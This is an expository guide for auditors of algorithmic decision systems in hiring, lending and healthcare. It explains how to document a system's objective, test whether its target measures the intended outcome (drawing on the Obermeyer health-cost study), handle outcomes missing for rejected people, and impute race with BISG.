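The entry for **the loss function and any constraints** comes from the training configuration. It includes the weights on different kinds of mistake, any limit on group differences, the measure developers used to choose between finished models, and any later adjustment of the scores. The strongest check is to retrain the model from the recorded settings and see whether the retrained model reproduces the deployed system's scores.

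An easier check is to compare predicted and actual rates. Robot Laura, which warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating, uses death in hospital as its target. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that, in an audited sample, it predicted that 31.2 per cent of men would die, and 17.4 per cent did. The over-prediction was deliberate, because it means the system misses fewer patients, though it also raises more false alarms. An entry that read "estimates the risk of death" would leave out that choice.

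For **the cut-off**, the auditor records the number, the date, who chose it and why. The evidence is the live settings and their change history. In the decision log, every refused score should be lower than every accepted one. If any is not, the entry is wrong, or a rule or a person has intervened.

Accuracy figures cannot replace this entry. The child-welfare system raised alerts for the top 5 per cent of children. Its reported accuracy of 0.94 measured how well it ranked children across all cut-offs, but at the 5 per cent cut-off it missed about one in four of the children who were separated from their families. A vendor's record may also be too general. Robot Laura's alert thresholds are negotiated with each hospital's medical team, so each hospital needs its own entry.

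**Fixed rules before and after the model** are easiest to find by counting applications. Suppose people start 10,000 applications and 9,100 reach the model, but the recorded rules account for only 600 of the missing 900. Either applicants abandoned the other 300 or the record lacks a rule, and the auditor can submit test applications to find out which. The count has to begin at the start of the form to catch rules like Earnest's immigration rule.

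For **human overrides**, the auditor compares the system's recommendation with the final decision in each logged case. The auditor counts refusals that staff changed to approvals separately from approvals they changed to refusals. Interviews then help to explain why staff made those changes. An entry that says "staff make the final decision" is doubtful if staff have changed only three of the last 4,000 recommendations.

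The last field is **the measure used to judge the owning team**. It matters because the team can change almost everything else in the record. A lending team with a bonus for loan volume has a reason to lower the cut-off, even if its model predicts default perfectly. Auditors can find evidence of the measure in bonus plans, quarterly targets and managers' dashboards, and can check the entry against past releases. If a team says it aims for fewer defaults, but managers approved every version that raised volume and rejected two that reduced defaults, the entry should be loan volume.

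### A worked record: pymetrics

The hiring vendor pymetrics screened job applicants with short online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, it trained a model to tell two groups of players apart. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the positive examples were at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role, and the negative examples were random profiles from the pymetrics database.

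Those labels determine what such a model predicts. For any style of play, let S be the share of the chosen employees who play that way and D the share of database players who do. If the two groups have equal weight in training, the best possible model gives that style a score of S / (S + D), which exceeds 0.5 exactly when the style is more common among the chosen employees than in the database. (The company used a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the groups instead of calculating this formula, but it learned from the same labels.) The formula has no term for job performance, so the model predicts similarity to current staff.

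The system's objective can be far from "will do the job well", as an invented example shows. An employer has 100 salespeople, of whom 80 play cautiously and 20 play boldly, while the database is split evenly between the two styles. Cautious applicants score 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62, and bold applicants score 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model recommends the cautious applicants and rejects the bold ones. But in this example only 40 of the 80 cautious salespeople (50%) are good at the job, compared with 16 of the 20 bold ones (80%).

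An earlier audit, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), described the positive examples more narrowly, as typically 50 to 100 high-performing employees. Narrowing the examples this way has limited benefit, because the model would still compare good salespeople with strangers from the database when it would need to compare them with weaker salespeople. It would therefore still learn whom the employer tended to hire. Trained on only the 56 good salespeople in the example, it would still give cautious applicants 0.59 and bold ones 0.36.

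Similarity to current staff may still be a decent guide to ability, if the employer hires and keeps good people for reasons that the games capture. The company also studied the performance of applicants its clients hired. But Wilson and colleagues did not examine whether the games predict job performance, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of it. The labels show that there is an objective gap, but not how much it matters.

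The company added a constraint. It would deploy a model only if every group's impact ratio, meaning its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, was at least 0.8 among a separate set of test players. (Real applicants may fare differently.) An employer's record for one vacancy might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and purpose | Choose whom to consider for interview; find people who will do the job well | The employer's own statement, from before it bought the system |
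| Target variable | Chosen employee, or random player from the database | The list of chosen employees and the reason for each choice |
| Missing from training | Capable people the employer never hired, who can appear only as negative examples | The staff list compared with the payroll, including people who have left |
| Loss and constraints | Separate the two groups as well as possible; impact ratios of at least 0.8 on test players | The code for this particular model, since some clients asked for changes |
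| Cut-off | Typically the 50th percentile for "recommended" and the 70th for "highly recommended" | The live settings, and whose scores the percentiles refer to |
| Fixed rules | The employer may add filters, such as a CV screen | Settings in the employer's recruitment software |
| Human overrides | Unknown; Bommasani and colleagues think employers very likely reject people the model does not recommend | Recommendations matched to final decisions |
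| Team's measure | Unknown | Recruiters' targets, such as days taken to fill a vacancy |

The auditors' work on the constraint is a good example of how to prove an entry. They read the source code and eight of the notebooks in which the company's data scientists built models. They then tried to get a biased model past the checks by feeding in manipulated employee data, and failed. But they found that the live system did not repeat the test, so a data scientist could in principle have uploaded an untested model. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist to prevent this. The auditors also watched an employee train and deploy a model, to confirm that the code they had read was the code in use. An internal auditor can also check that the live model file is identical to the one that passed review.

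### When no training objective is visible

A vendor may decline to reveal how it trained the model it sells. The buyer should ask in writing for the labels, the training population, the constraints and the measure used for tuning, and record any missing answer as "unknown", with the date of any refusal. Marketing copy is not an acceptable substitute. The buyer can still complete the fields it controls, including the cut-off, the fixed rules and the overrides. Sometimes the buyer also holds the most important evidence, as pymetrics's clients did when they chose which employees their models would imitate. But 42 of pymetrics's models served positions at more than one company, so a buyer should also ask whose employees its model was trained on.

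The objective of a ranking system tuned to clicks is usually spread over a scoring formula, a log of user behaviour and a series of experiments. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) notes that a system has vastly different effects if it promotes posts likely to attract "likes" rather than long comments. The entry therefore has to name the exact user action being optimised and its weight in the formula.

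Imagine a recruitment site that ranks candidates by 0.7 times the predicted chance that a recruiter clicks on them plus 0.3 times the predicted chance that the recruiter writes to them. It optimises for recruiters' first impressions, including their prejudices, even if the company says it finds the best match. Candidates near the bottom get few clicks partly because few recruiters see them, and this belongs in the field on missing data. To check the entry, the auditor can re-rank some logged searches with the recorded weights. If the order differs from the logged one, the formula includes something the entry leaves out. The results of past experiments will also show which measure had to improve before managers released a change.

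An employer may prompt a general-purpose language model to grade CVs against a rubric. Nobody trained the model for that decision, so the prompt and rubric are the closest thing to a written objective. The record should include the full text of both, the model's exact version and settings, any example answers, and the code that turns the model's reply into a decision.

The format of the model's reply also matters. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compared six formats, including pass/fail verdicts, grades, numerical scores and rubrics. A pass/fail verdict leaves the shortlist entirely to the model, while a rubric gives a recruiter detailed findings to weigh. All the models reliably noticed additional preferred qualifications when the rubric included an instruction to look for them.

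A prompt shows what the employer asked for, but the model may do something else. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gave models pairs of CVs in which one candidate was clearly better qualified. The models did not always choose that candidate, and they did worse when the CVs were similar. The claim that a system "selects the best-qualified applicant" therefore needs testing on the employer's own vacancies.

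An auditor can also estimate the criteria the model applies in practice. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, did this at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. They built 10,800 artificial profiles that varied in skills, experience, daily rate, reputation and other attributes, and paired each with 16 project descriptions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model used on the platform, scored all 172,800 pairs out of ten, three times each. Because the attributes varied independently, a simple regression could estimate how much each one affected the score.

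A weighted sum of the attributes explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores. Freelancers with too little experience or no previous work on the platform received the largest penalties. A marketplace's managers may or may not want to penalise newcomers, but they would not discover the penalty by reading a prompt whose only instruction is to estimate how likely a freelancer is to be hired.

The results apply to one model and one prompt. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that asking for the chance of being hired led the model to factor in whether the freelancer would accept the job. Asking for a "quality score" might not have that effect. The weights also varied between groups, so the averages are incomplete. An employer can run a much smaller version. Five attributes with two values each make 32 profiles, and pairing each profile with five job advertisements makes 160 cases. The employer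 should repeat the exercise whenever the prompt or the model changes. Scoring a fixed set of old applications every week would help reveal a change the vendor has not announced.

### What published formats leave out

Organisations may already have documents that cover part of this. Datasheets describe a dataset and model cards describe a trained model. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed Reward Reports as a third document, about the optimisation problem itself. (In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the reward is the quantity it tries to maximise.)

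Gilbert and colleagues object that model cards omit why developers chose a particular learning method, what they expected of it and what evidence would count against their assumptions. A model card also describes a model at one moment, so even a series of them can miss how updates change a system's effects. Because model cards focus on the model, they are unlikely to record an employer's cut-off or its recruiters' habits.

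Reward Reports come much closer to a record of the system's objective. In them, developers describe the system's goal, how they built and measured the reward, and known cases in which similar systems gamed their targets. Developers also list measures they use to tune the system but leave out of the reward, which may reveal the team's real priorities. The format can cover systems that learn by methods other than reinforcement learning, but its list of questions has no separate entries for the cut-off, fixed rules or staff overrides. It also does not require proof of each answer, so a developer could give wrong answers in good faith.

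Its most useful feature for an auditor is the changelog, a dated list of what changed and why, along with a list of events that require an update. For an objective record, those events would include a new cut-off, an edited prompt, a new model version and a change in the team's targets. The reasons should be recorded as carefully as the settings, because an auditor can learn more about what a lender is optimising from an entry like "Sales director lowered the cut-off from 620 to 600 to meet the quarterly volume target" than from the loss function.

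## Testing whether the target measures what was intended

An objective record can show that a hospital predicts patients' costs when it wants to know their needs, but it can't show whether the difference changes who gets help. To find out, an auditor needs a measure of the intended outcome that played no part in training the model. The auditor then checks whether people with the same score have the same outcome, whichever group they belong to.

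### The equal-score test

Let Y* be the intended outcome, such as a patient's need for care. The auditor calculates E[Y* | score, group], the average of Y* among people with a given score in a given group. If the averages are equal across groups at every score, a score means the same thing for each group with respect to Y*. If they differ, the system is underestimating Y* for one group relative to another. For example, if a high score brings extra care and women are sicker than men at the same score, a woman has to be sicker than a man to get that care. In lending, where a high score brings a loan, a group that repays more often than others at the same score is being scored too low.

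The playbook by Obermeyer and colleagues describes how to run this test. The auditor ranks people by score, divides them into bins such as tenths, and plots the average of Y* in each bin, with error bars and a separate line for each group. If the lines are hard to tell apart, the auditor can run a statistical test at the cut-off. It is safer to compare people in a narrow band of scores around the cut-off than everyone above it, because one group may have more people with very high scores.

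The auditor should also draw the chart with the target variable in place of Y*. A gap in this chart means the model predicts its own target badly for one group, perhaps because the training data contained too few members of that group. But the absence of a gap is only weak evidence that the target measures what was intended, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a health service gives extra care to patients whose predicted cost is at least $8,000 a year. Care costs $1,000 per chronic condition in group A and $700 in group B, because patients in B get less care for the same illnesses. Even if the model predicts every patient's cost perfectly, a patient in A qualifies with 8 conditions, while a patient in B needs 12, because 11 would cost only $7,700.

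An auditor who compares the predictions with costs finds no errors. Everyone with a score of $7,000, for example, goes on to cost $7,000. But at that score, the average number of conditions, E[Y* | score, group], is 7 in group A and 10 in group B. More data or a more powerful model would not close this gap, because the model already predicts costs perfectly.

### The health-cost case

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in October 2019, described the real case behind this example. US health systems were using a commercial model to choose patients for high-risk care management, a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored roughly 200 million Americans a year. Outsiders seldom see how a commercial system works, but the researchers had the model's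 inputs, target and scores, as well as the patients' later medical records.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

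The model predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The researchers then compared the groups by number of active chronic conditions instead of cost. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions, 26 per cent more than the 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

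This was because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Although everyone in the study had insurance, the researchers suggest that poverty still made it harder for some patients to get to a doctor, and that distrust or doctors' biases may have further reduced Black patients' care.

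To show how the gap affected enrolment, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The second figure comes from a simulation that used illnesses patients had in the year after scoring, data that were not available to any model at the time of scoring. People often misread it. Ragnedda and Ruiu, for example, present it as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. To estimate that effect realistically, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, each with a different target, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

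| Target variable | Black patients in the top 3 per cent | Share of everyone's total costs | Share of everyone's avoidable costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, but the patients selected accounted for less of the total spending. A hospital that wanted only to find its most expensive patients could reasonably have kept the original target. But total cost was a questionable target even for a hospital that cared mostly about its budget, because these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the model trained on total cost was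 worse at finding avoidable costs than the one trained on them directly.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. The share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had chosen those with the most predicted conditions within each band. An organisation shouldn't assume that staff who can override a score will correct for a bad target.

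The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758, and they agreed to keep working on a version for release.

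*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later study of the same case, examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients a biased target selects. Some inputs can worsen the effect of such a target. For example, the distance from a patient's home to the nearest hospital may improve a forecast of cost precisely because people who live far away get less care. An auditor who finds a gap should therefore check the inputs as well as the target, although the target is usually the better place to start.

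### Outcomes missing for rejected people

The hospital had medical records for patients whether or not they joined the programme. Lenders and employers have no comparable record of outcomes for the people they reject, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most. For example, if a lender refuses people who would have repaid, its data won't show those mistakes.

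The missing outcomes can reverse the result of an equal-score test. Suppose that a lender's staff often overrode its model, and that among applicants with the same score, they accepted 80 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B. Of the accepted borrowers, 10 per cent in A and 8 per cent in B defaulted. Group B appears safer, so its scores look too low. But staff may have refused the riskiest applicants in B for reasons that the data don't include, in which case B's default rate could have been higher than A's if everyone had been accepted.

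Without an assumption about how many refused applicants would have defaulted, the auditor can only put wide bounds on each group's default rate. For everyone in group A with this score, the rate is 8 per cent if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted and 28 per cent if all of them would have. For group B, the range is 4 to 54 per cent.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) narrows such ranges by assuming a limit on how far refused applicants can differ from accepted ones with the same recorded details. Let d be the default rate among accepted applicants, p the share accepted, and δ how many percentage points higher the default rate would have been among refused applicants. The rate for everyone is then d + (1 − p)δ. In the example, that is 10 + 0.2δ for group A and 8 + 0.5δ for group B. The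 two are equal when δ is about 6.7. Above that, group B is the riskier group and its scores are too high.

Rambachan and colleagues call this the "breakdown" level. The auditor then has to judge whether a difference of 6.7 points is plausible, and interviews with the staff who made the overrides can help. The real δ may also differ between the groups, so the auditor should try several combinations. The researchers applied their method to personal loans at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored the problem would have suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. The researchers calculated how different the missing applicants would have to be for that gap to disappear.

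Such bounds work only where the lender accepted some applicants with the score in question. If it refused everyone below the cut-off, the auditor has to find outcomes elsewhere. Credit bureau records may show whether refused applicants defaulted on other loans. The lender could also approve a random sample of people just below the cut-off. In the earlier example, a repaid loan earned $500 and a default cost $9,500. At those figures, the lender would lose about $150,000 on 500 such loans if 8 per cent defaulted. Borrowers who default suffer too, so the sample should stay small and close to the cut-off.

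Auditors can sometimes use differences between decision-makers in place of a deliberate experiment. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, studied bail in New York City, where courts assign judges to defendants roughly at random. If one judge released everyone, that judge's cases would show how often all defendants miss court or commit new offences. No judge does, so the researchers extrapolated from the most lenient ones. They estimated that a conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. A model that corrected for this, and for the missing outcomes, was also more accurate. A bank could try the same method if it assigns applications to underwriters at random and some underwriters approve many more than others.

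Arnold and colleagues compared scores among people with equal outcomes, which is the reverse of the equal-score test, and the two methods can give different results. For example, two groups of 100 borrowers might each have a default rate of 80 per cent among people with high risk scores and 20 per cent among people with low ones. The equal-score test would show no difference between the groups. But if 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second have high risk scores, then 80 per cent of the first group's defaulters have high scores, compared with 50 per cent of the second group's. The equal-score test is usually more suitable for finding an objective gap, because the organisation knows the score but not the outcome when it decides.

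Some organisations fill in the missing outcomes with a second model. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explores this approach for lenders and others who make repeated decisions. It is convenient, but a model trained only on accepted people can carry over the differences the auditor is worried about. The auditor should at least report how the result changes under other assumptions. Comparing selection rates avoids this problem because it requires no outcomes.

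### Labels that record someone's opinion

An employer might train a hiring model on managers' ratings of existing staff. Suppose managers rate women half a point lower than men who do equally good work, on a scale of one to five. Among people the model scores at 3.5, men's and women's ratings will both average 3.5, and an auditor who uses the ratings as Y* will find no gap. But unbiased managers would have given those women an average of 4. The independent measure has to come from a source other than the people who produced the labels. Sales figures might serve, if men and women have equally good territories, or the employer could ask outsiders to grade anonymous work samples.

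Medicine has the same problem. The playbook by Obermeyer and colleagues lists a standard grade for knee arthritis based on what radiologists see in an X-ray. Radiologists miss some causes of pain that affect underserved groups, so a model could match their grades perfectly and still overlook patients in pain. An auditor could use patients' own reports of pain as Y*.

The playbook also describes an audit of emergency triage, in which hospitals decide who should see a doctor first. The usual index combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a forecast of the resources the patient will use. To get an independent measure, the researchers asked emergency doctors and experienced nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss, and looked for those conditions in patients' later diagnoses and test results. The index caught critical conditions much more often in white patients than in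 Black patients.

For triage, the researchers cared more about missed emergencies than about equal averages at each score. Seeing a patient who turns out to be fine takes a few minutes, while leaving a critically ill patient in the waiting room could be fatal. In the care programme, by contrast, each place given to the wrong patient was unavailable to someone else. The auditor should choose a comparison that suits the decision.

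### Feedback from the system's own decisions

A successful programme can distort both a model's training data and the equal-score test. Suppose patients in two groups have the same score and would each have five flare-ups next year without the programme, which prevents two for each patient enrolled. If the hospital enrols half of group A and a tenth of group B, patients in A will average 4 flare-ups in the later records and those in B will average 4.8. The auditor might conclude that the model underestimates B's needs, even though unequal enrolment caused the gap. That inequality would be a separate problem. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind in the health-cost case. Where possible, an auditor should measure need before the decision takes effect.

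Using a model can also bias the data that trains its next version. An insurer that sends its fraud investigators mainly to one district will find most of its fraud there, and a model trained on their findings will give that district's claims higher scores, which sends investigators back there. The remedy is to investigate a small random sample of claims regardless of score and to use only that sample for the test. The US tax authority's random audits, mentioned earlier, provide this kind of evidence.

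### Engagement against stated preference

Social media ranking systems combine several of these difficulties. They usually optimise engagement, such as clicks, likes and replies, while their owners say the aim is to show people content they value. Asking people whether they value what they are shown provides an independent measure.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking showed people tweets they wanted to see. The study involved 806 US users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking had chosen for each person, and the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

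The users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking only 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary) higher than those in the chronological feed, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. The ranking also favoured angry tweets and tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking increased the time people spent on the site. The system was succeeding by the company's measure, so an auditor who looked only at engagement would have judged it a success.

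Ranking by stated preferences has problems too. When the researchers re-ranked the same tweets by what each person said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell. But this was mostly because people saw fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side hardly changed. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and half of them came from Twitter's ranking, so the results might differ on a real feed. A platform that wants its users to encounter opposing views would need a third measure.

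In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 US users of the same site, now called X, about their values and compared these with the values expressed in posts that the ranking promoted. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values that the ranking promoted had an average correlation of −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

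Replies may be part of the reason. They made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but the site's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. People often reply to posts they disagree with, so if Democrats argue with posts they dislike, the ranking may show them more of those posts. The researchers have not tested this explanation experimentally. An auditor inside the company could test it by removing replies from the formula for a random group of users and later asking them what they thought of their feeds.

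### If every measure is flawed

One objection to the equal-score test is that Y* is never quite the intended outcome either. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed illnesses, so it misses people who never see a doctor. It also doesn't measure who would benefit most from extra care, which the hospital needed to know. The health programme assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a general version of this objection. Decision-makers often care about what would happen under a different decision, but no dataset contains that, so they have to infer it from what they know about the subject.

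The objection is correct, but an imperfect measure can still settle the question if the auditor knows which way it errs. Black patients in the health-cost case had less access to care, so doctors had probably missed more of their illnesses, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one. To attribute the gap to missed diagnoses, someone would have to argue that doctors had missed about a fifth of white patients' conditions and none of Black patients'. Auditors can do this calculation for almost any measure, and it is often more persuasive than a debate about whether the measure is valid.

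Auditors can also use several measures with different weaknesses. A blood test does not depend on a doctor's opinion, but the patient still has to turn up for it. Obermeyer and colleagues repeated their test with blood pressure and several laboratory results, and most of these agreed with the count of conditions. If the measures had disagreed, the auditor would have had to report that the answer depends on how the hospital defines need, and ask its managers to choose a definition.

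Where the existing records are too poor for either approach, the organisation can carefully label a small sample. Two clinicians could separately review the full notes of 200 patients from each group whose scores are near the cut-off, without knowing the patients' race or score. If the number of conditions per patient has a standard deviation of 3, the estimated gap between the groups will have a margin of error of about 0.6 conditions, which is small enough to detect a gap as large as the one in the health-cost case. Yes-or-no outcomes need larger samples. For example, distinguishing a default rate of 10 per cent from 15 per cent takes about 700 people in each group.

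A small sample may also help the organisation choose a better target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a sample of 1,024 patients from the health-cost data, balanced by race, was enough to choose among total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as the target. That is about 3 per cent of the available records, so a hospital could compare possible targets before paying to collect better data on everyone.

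## Obtaining data on protected characteristics

To compare groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to which group, but many organisations have never recorded this information. US lenders generally may not ask about race or sex, except on mortgages, where a separate statute requires them to record race and ethnicity. The auditor can use four sources, in order of preference: people's own answers, records held elsewhere in the organisation, a survey of a sample, and imputation, which means estimating a person's group from other data.

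### Four sources

People's own answers are usually the most accurate data on protected characteristics. An employer can put a voluntary form at the end of a job application and tell applicants that recruiters will not see it. The main weakness is that many people leave the form blank.

Other departments may already hold the data. A bank normally has every customer's date of birth, and it has the race of customers who have applied for a mortgage. Matching credit-card applicants to old mortgage files takes little work, but people who apply for mortgages tend to be better off than other card applicants, so a disparity among them may be unusually small. The auditor should check whether the matched and unmatched applicants have similar approval rates, and whether the law allows the bank to reuse the records.

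For a survey, the auditor draws a random sample of everyone the system has assessed, including those it rejected. If 500 people in each of two groups reply and the system selected about half of each group, the estimated gap in selection rates has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Rejected applicants may be less willing to reply, but the organisation knows what it decided for everyone in the sample, so the auditor can compare selection rates between people who replied and people who did not. A US lender should take legal advice before running such a survey, since the ban on asking has only a few exceptions.

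Imputation covers nearly everyone but misclassifies some people. Sex is easier to impute than race, and the method can be simple. The CFPB's *Preventing illegal discrimination in auto lending* describes lenders looking up first names in a Social Security database that counts how many boys and girls received each name in each year.

### From a name and an address to a probability

The standard US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) sets out the steps. The auditor tidies each surname and looks it up in a Census Bureau list that gives the racial make-up of people with that name. For example, 73 per cent of people called Smith were non-Hispanic white in the list the bureau used. The auditor then matches the address to a small census area, looks up who lives there, and combines the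 two figures with Bayes' rule:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(group | area) / P(group)

Here P(group) is the group's share of the national population. The auditor calculates the right-hand side for every group, then scales the results to add up to 100 per cent. Without the division by P(group), the formula would count a group's size twice, because a large group is common both among people with a given surname and among residents of a given area.

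According to *Testing racial predictions with BISG*, 34 per cent of people with the surname Johnson are Black and 54 per cent are white. The table shows the probability calculation for a Ms Johnson who lives in a hypothetical area where half the residents are Black.

| Group | Share of Johnsons | Share of the area | Share of the US | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 34% | 50% | 12% | 1.42 | 78% |
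| White | 54% | 40% | 58% | 0.37 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 11% | 10% | 30% | 0.04 | 2% |

The formula assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. That is doubtful for a category as broad as "Asian", because people of Chinese and Vietnamese descent have different surnames and often live in different places.

A variant called BIFSG also uses first names. The auditor multiplies each product by P(group | first name) / P(group). If 60 per cent of people with Ms Johnson's first name are Black, 30 per cent are white and 10 per cent belong to other groups, the probability that she is Black rises from 78 to 97 per cent. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) explains that first names are especially helpful for identifying Black people, who often share surnames with white people but have distinctive first names.

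In April 2026, the Census Bureau published racial breakdowns for 156,620 surnames and, for the first time, 53,616 first names (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026, *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*). Both lists leave out names with fewer than 100 bearers and so miss about a tenth of the population. For someone with an unlisted surname, BISG usually relies on the racial make-up of the area alone. The CFPB instead dropped such people from its analysis. Either choice affects some groups more than others. In North Carolina and Florida, 16 to 18 per cent of Asian voters and 10 to 12 per cent of Hispanic voters had unlisted surnames, compared with 6 to 11 per cent of white voters. Dasanaike and Imai reduced the problem with a model that estimates race from the spelling of unlisted names, which worked best when given the full name.

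Few countries outside the US publish such tables. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, replace them with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. To correct for flaws in the lists, their method compares where people with similar names live against where each group lives. They tested it on US voters and on Lebanon's voter registry, which records religious sect. It did about as well as ordinary BISG where the two could be compared.

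### How accuracy differs by group

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used BIFSG to label each of 1.85 million North Carolina voters with their most probable racial group, then compared the labels with the race the voters had stated. The labels were right for 81 per cent of voters overall, but the rates for individual groups, calculated from the study's counts, vary widely.

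| Group | Share of people with this label who belong to the group | Share of the group's members who get this label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 86% | 91% |
| Black | 74% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 74% | 79% |
| Asian | 67% | 57% |
| Other | 20% | 13% |

Nearly a third of Black voters were labelled "white". Labels can miss an even larger share of a group and still have high overall accuracy. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) found that, in six southern states, labels based on a 50 per cent threshold were 80 to 90 per cent accurate but identified only about 30 to 50 per cent of the people they were meant to identify.

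The errors also correlate with income. Dasanaike and Imai confirm an earlier finding that BISG overestimates how many people in wealthy areas are white. In a lending audit, it is therefore likely to mislabel many of the better-off Black applicants as white, and these applicants are also more likely to get loans.

### How mislabelling changes a disparity

Suppose an employer selects 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, an impact ratio of 0.67. The auditor has only imputed labels. Of the people labelled A, 5 per cent are really B, and of the people labelled B, 30 per cent are really A. The measured rates are then:

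- A: 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 40 = 59 per cent
- B: 0.70 × 40 + 0.30 × 60 = 46 per cent

The measured ratio is 0.78. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 13, or by 35 per cent, which is the sum of the two error rates. Chasalow and colleagues prove that this holds in general for two groups in the same area, if people's names are unrelated to the outcome once their race is known.

The calculation assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome within each true group, so the employer selects 60 per cent of the A people whom the auditor has mislabelled, just as it does other A people. If this assumption is false, the measured gap can be too large instead.

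For example, suppose 1,000 people have each label and the true selection rates are still 60 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. The 300 A people mislabelled as B live in poor, mostly B areas, and the employer selects only 40 per cent of them. The 50 B people mislabelled as A live in wealthy, mostly A areas, and the employer selects 60 per cent of them. The measured rates are then 66 per cent for A and 39 per cent for B, which gives a ratio of 0.59 instead of the true 0.67. The disparity looks worse than it is, even though the error rates have not changed.

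Xin and colleagues found that imputed race labels overstated one premium gap and understated another in the same data. They assigned each North Carolina voter the average car insurance premium for the voter's postcode, age and sex. Based on voters' stated race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Random mislabelling at the observed rates would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the imputed labels gave $3.42, because both the labelling errors and the premiums depended on postcode. For Hispanic voters, the imputed labels gave a gap of $3.32 instead of $3.55. Real insurers also price on driving records and other personal details, so postcode may have less effect in an actual audit.

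An auditor can avoid labels by using the probabilities directly. Someone with a 78 per cent probability of being Black counts as 0.78 of a Black applicant and 0.22 of an applicant from other groups. This gives more accurate group counts. Among Florida voters, Chasalow and colleagues found that labels overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points, while average probabilities understated it by 1.4 points.

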